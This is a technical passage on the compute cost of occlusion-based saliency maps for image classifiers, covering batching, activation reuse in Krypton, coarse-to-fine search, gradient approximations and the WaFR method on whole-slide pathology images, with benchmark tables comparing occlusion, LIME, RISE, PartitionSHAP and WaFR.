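Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of forward passes, while the mask size matters much less. Doubling the mask's width to 64 pixels at a stride of 2 only lowers the number of positions from 9,409 to 6,561, so a larger mask greatly reduces the number of passes only if the tester also lengthens the stride. A larger mask and a longer stride both make the map coarser.

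Precautions against misleading maps multiply the number of passes. Testing two fills at three mask sizes takes six maps, and averaging over ten sampled fills, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, takes ten passes per position. Sliding a 10-pixel patch one pixel at a time across a 224-pixel image, with ten samples at each position, takes 462,250 passes. In *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (2019), Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou cite a figure of 500,000 passes for one image with Zintgraf's method, which took an hour on a graphics processor (GPU), or about 7 milliseconds per pass.

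LIME was slow too. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes.

Studies that compare several models must compute every map again for each model. Re Depaolini and Hasson hid squares of three sizes around every pixel, producing 150,528 altered pictures per image, and averaged the predictions of 60 model variants. Running all 60 separately on every altered picture would take about nine million passes per image, or 12.5 hours at 5 milliseconds each. Much of this computation is avoidable, because each unchanging pretrained network needs to process an altered picture only once, and all the variants built on it can use the result.

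A gradient map needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) timed several methods on artificial images 2,048 pixels wide. The plain gradient took 0.003 seconds. Occlusion took 0.21 seconds with only 50 passes, and RISE took 136 seconds with 4,096 passes.

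The time doesn't depend only on the number of passes. In the same test, LIME took 171 seconds for 1,000 passes, while KernelSHAP, which also fits a weighted sum to randomly masked images, took 4.9 seconds for 1,002. Most of LIME's time must have gone into something other than the passes, such as preparing the altered images.

### Batching

The forward passes in an occlusion test do not depend on each other's results, so a tester can split them among several computers or run many altered images through one processor as a batch. Batching saves time because the processor loads the weights and sets up the calculation once for the whole batch, and because a GPU runs more efficiently when it does many calculations at once.

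Batching doesn't save any computation, since the network still performs every multiplication for every image. Nakandala and colleagues found that batching alone made the test less than twice as fast. Larger batches also need more memory. Using more computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Reusing activations

Most of that work is redundant, because two altered images differ only where their masks lie. Nakandala and colleagues built a tool called Krypton that avoids much of it. Krypton runs the original image through the classifier once and stores the activations of every layer. For each mask position, it recalculates only the activations that the hidden pixels can affect and reuses the stored values for the rest.

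In a convolutional network, each activation depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer before it. If the altered area is $w$ pixels wide, a filter $K$ wide that moves $S$ pixels at a time spreads the change over at most

$$w' = \left\lceil \frac{w + K - 1}{S} \right\rceil$$

activations in the next layer, or the whole layer if that is narrower. VGG16, a widely used network, has five blocks. In each, two or three layers of 3-pixel filters widen the altered area by 2 apiece, and then a pooling layer halves the width of everything. Applying the formula to a 16-pixel mask in the middle of a 224-pixel image gives:

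| Block | Width of the layer | Width affected by the end of the block | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The altered area stays about the same width from layer to layer, but the layers get smaller until it fills the last one. Reuse therefore avoids nearly all the computation in the early layers and none in the last. Across all the convolutional layers, it removes about 85% of the multiplications, for a theoretical speed-up of 6.8 times.

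Nakandala and colleagues measured 5.4 on an ordinary processor (CPU) and 3.9 on a GPU, compared with running full passes in batches. Their mask was 16 pixels wide and moved 4 pixels at a time. Other networks gained less because changes spread through them faster:

| Network | Exact map, CPU | Exact map, GPU | Approximate map, CPU | Approximate map, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8 to 34.5 | 8.6 to 16.0 |
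| ResNet18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 14.8 | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 to 8.0 | 2.3 to 4.5 |

The 0.7 means that reuse made Inception-v3 slower on the GPU. Copying stored activations takes time and can leave the GPU idle. Their first GPU version copied the pieces one after another and was slower than running every pass in full, so they had to write special code to copy them in parallel.

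The exact version of Krypton gives the same map as the ordinary test, but it needs access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. It also wouldn't help much with a vision transformer, because the first attention layer lets every patch affect every other patch, leaving almost nothing to reuse after that layer.

Krypton adds two shortcuts for the approximate maps. The first stops the altered area from growing beyond a set fraction of a layer and keeps the old activations outside it. Ignoring the edge of the affected area should do little harm, because a hidden pixel has many paths through the network to the activations near the centre but few to those at the edge. The second shortcut is a coarse-to-fine search.

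### Searching coarsely first

Krypton's search makes a rough map with a long stride, then repeats the test with a short stride only where the rough map shows the largest drops. If the long stride is $s_1$, the short one is $s$ and the second round covers a fraction $r$ of the image, the number of passes falls by a factor of

$$\frac{s_1^2}{s^2 + r s_1^2}$$

With the 32-pixel mask from the first table, a tester could start with 49 positions at stride 32 and then use stride 2 on a quarter of the image. That takes about 2,400 passes instead of 9,409, or 12 seconds instead of 47. The speed-up can't exceed $1/r$, or 4 here, however coarse the first round is.

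The first round can miss the cue, in which case the second round won't test that area. Nakandala and colleagues acknowledge this risk, particularly for cues smaller than the mask. They chose $r$ based on the expected size of the important area, using 0.1 for retina scans, 0.25 for ImageNet and 0.4 for chest X-rays. They also set the search's target speed-up to 5, 3 and 2 respectively, so the wide ranges in the table partly reflect these choices.

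Someone looking for an unknown shortcut can't choose $r$ this way. A radiologist may know roughly how much area pneumonia usually covers in an X-ray, but not how much an unsuspected cue would cover.

Nakandala and colleagues also checked how much their other approximation, the limit on the altered area, changed the maps. They measured the visual similarity between the approximate and exact maps, where 1 means identical, and used sample images to choose a limit that gave a similarity of 0.9. The similarity was above 0.9 in 80% of cases and never fell below 0.8. The approximate maps therefore look similar to the exact ones overall, but a small cue could disappear from a map without lowering its similarity much.

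### Replacing the passes with one gradient

Uchiyama and colleagues had an even larger number of passes to deal with, because they sampled several fills for each hidden region of a video. Their solution was to estimate all the altered outputs from a single gradient. If $r_u$ is the fill's value at pixel $u$, the estimated occlusion score is

$$\phi_p(x) \approx \sum_{u \in p} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_u}\,(x_u - r_u),$$

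where the sum runs over the pixels under the mask. One forward pass and one backward pass supply everything the formula needs. Moving the mask then only means adding up a different set of numbers.

The estimate is exact for the four-pixel classifier. For a deep network, it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the original pixels to the fill. Uchiyama and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the hidden region is typically small. But hiding a small region can still change the input substantially, since a grey square over a dog's face can replace everything the classifier was using.

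The additive snow classifier shows how far off the estimate can be. As one of its three snow tiles starts to fade out, the probability of "wolf" falls at a rate of 0.075 per tile, so the estimated score is 0.075. Hiding the whole tile lowers the probability by 0.192, because the sigmoid gets steeper as the logit falls. Using the logit instead of the probability fixes this here, since the estimated and real drops are both 2, but it wouldn't for a network whose logits are nonlinear too.

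The approximation also loses much of the benefit of sampling fills. Because the formula is linear in the fill, averaging the estimated score over a hundred sampled fills gives the same result as estimating it once with the average of those fills. If the samples are sharp textures that average to a blur, the result is the same as the estimate for a blurred fill.

### Training a network to predict the map

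Another option is to make ordinary occlusion maps for a large set of images and train a second network to predict them. Each new map then takes one forward pass through the second network.

A tester has to compute the training maps before saving any time. At stride 2, computing them for 10,000 images would take 5.4 days (see the first table), not counting training. The tester would need maps for many more images than that to save time overall, and would have to start again if the classifier changed.

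A more serious problem is that predicted maps can miss shortcuts, because each map is a guess, based on other photographs, about what the test would show. If nearly all the training maps mark the animal, the second network may mark the animal in a new photograph even when the classifier relied on the background. A tester should therefore run the real test on any photograph that matters, and on a random sample of the others.

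### WaFR and very large images

The number of passes grows quickly with image size. Covering an image 8,192 pixels wide with patches 8 pixels wide takes $1 + (8192/8)^2$, or 1,048,577, passes, even if the patches don't overlap. Microscope scans of whole tissue samples are even larger. Those that Danese and colleagues tested were up to 110,848 pixels on a side.

Their method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), is a coarse-to-fine search that keeps dividing the image. For images wider than the classifier's standard input, it works like this:

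1. Run the classifier on the original image.
2. Divide the image into 16 squares and hide each one in turn.
3. Find the largest change in the logit at this level, and select every square whose change is more than a quarter of that.
4. Split each selected square into four and hide each of the quarters in turn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide.
6. Hide random sets of regions 127 times and fit a weighted sum to the results, to rank the areas that the search left undivided.

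The first two steps take 17 passes, and each split takes 4 more. If the search splits at most $k$ squares per level and there are $\ell$ levels of splitting, it needs no more than

$$17 + 4k\ell$$

passes, plus the 127 random masks. (Here $k$ is a number of squares, not the width of a mask.) An image 8,192 pixels wide has 8 levels. If the search splits three squares at each, it takes at most 113 passes, and the random masks bring the total to 240. Doubling the width of the image adds just one level.

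The bound is useful only if $k$ stays small. When the evidence covers much of the image, the search has to split many squares, and WaFR stops at a limit of 2,048 passes. Danese and colleagues tested this on artificial images 8,192 pixels wide, using a classifier that added up the evidence from each target. The search used 201 passes on average with one target and 772 with sixteen.

With a single checkerboard target, WaFR used about 170 to 220 passes, and its highest-ranked pixel was on the target at least 99.5% of the time at every image size. At 8,192 pixels, occlusion and RISE succeeded less than 1% and 25% of the time, respectively, with about the same number of passes. A single target is close to ideal for a search because all the evidence is in one small place. On crops of real tissue, WaFR's highest-ranked pixel was on the annotated tumour only 52% to 64% of the time, which was still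 better than most of the other methods.

### Whole slides

The slide classifier cuts a scan into patches 224 pixels wide, computes features for each patch separately, and then combines them into one answer. If every mask covers whole patches, the test can compute each patch's features once, store them, and reuse them, so each new pass only repeats the combining step.

Danese and colleagues compared the methods this way on 45 slides with tumours. The AUC here measures how well each method separates tumour patches from nearby patches that are mostly healthy. PartitionSHAP estimates a variant of Shapley values by dividing the image into smaller and smaller parts. The last column gives the median time on five other slides without stored features.

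| Method | Forward passes | AUC | Highest-ranked patch was tumour | Time without stored features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.624 | 12% | 5 minutes |
| PartitionSHAP | 500 | 0.736 | 2% | 53 minutes |
| RISE | 4,096 | 0.784 | 18% | 4.4 hours |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.815 | 19% | 1.1 hours |
| WaFR | 178 | 0.949 | 89% | 16 minutes |

Occlusion was at a disadvantage because it used only 49 masks, each thousands of pixels wide, but finer masks weren't a simple fix. On ten slides with a second classifier, Danese and colleagues also hid each patch separately, which took about 18,300 passes per slide. The highest-scoring patch was always tumour, but the AUC was only 0.561, lower than the 0.696 from the 49 large masks. This is probably because hiding one patch changes the classifier's output little when a slide has many tumour patches. WaFR reached an AUC of 0.939 with about 200 passes.

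WaFR also did better than occlusion and RISE in a deletion test on the slides. But Grad-CAM did better than WaFR both at finding tumours and in the deletion test, and it needs only one backward pass. On this evidence, someone with access to the slide classifier's internals has little reason to use WaFR.

### Ordinary photographs

At 224 pixels, WaFR hides random sets of regions 1,023 times and fits a weighted sum instead of searching. This takes 1,024 passes, while the occlusion test in the comparison used 50. That test used the settings in the first row of this section's first table, with non-overlapping 32-pixel tiles.

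The results below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Fidelity is the correlation, across random sets of patches, between a map's score for each set and the drop in output when that set is hidden.

| Method | Forward passes | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0 | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 |
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 |
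| LIME | 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 |
| PartitionSHAP | 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 |
| WaFR | 1,024 | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 |

WaFR had the best fidelity, PartitionSHAP was slightly better at deletion, and RISE was best at insertion. WaFR got close to PartitionSHAP with about a fifth of the forward passes. Occlusion did worse than a random map at deletion but far better than random on the other two measures. The grey sliding square also did worse than random at deletion on Places365 in Agarwal and Nguyen's tests. A finer stride might have improved occlusion's results, but it would have required more passes.

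Danese and colleagues also tried the search on 100 photographs of the 224-pixel size that most occlusion studies use. It used 306 passes on average instead of 1,024, but all three scores were worse. So the steep drop in passes on large images doesn't carry over to photographs of this size.

### What the search can miss

WaFR's fill could hide a snow shortcut. WaFR divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and replaces hidden pixels with the average colour of their grid square, which changes a smooth patch of snow very little. Danese and colleagues chose this fill partly because the search then needs fewer passes. On photographs of industrial defects, it took 98 passes on average, compared with 143 with a grey fill, because fewer large squares affected the output enough to need splitting. If the classifier relies on a smooth, pale area, the search may not split some of the squares that contain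 it.

Redundant evidence is a problem with any fill, and Danese and colleagues warn about it. When they tested a classifier that needed only one target on an image with four, WaFR found just one. The invented classifier that needs only one tile of snow would cause a worse error. The animal would have the largest effect at the first level, so the search would spend all its remaining passes on the animal.

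The 127 random masks might still detect the snow. But WaFR's final map ranks the small squares that the search found above everything else, so the animal would rank above the snow.

Real slides often contain this kind of repetition. Of the 45 tumour slides, 41 had several separate tumour areas. The top 5% of patches on WaFR's maps reached 52% of those areas on average, compared with 14% to 39% for the other methods that hide parts of the image.
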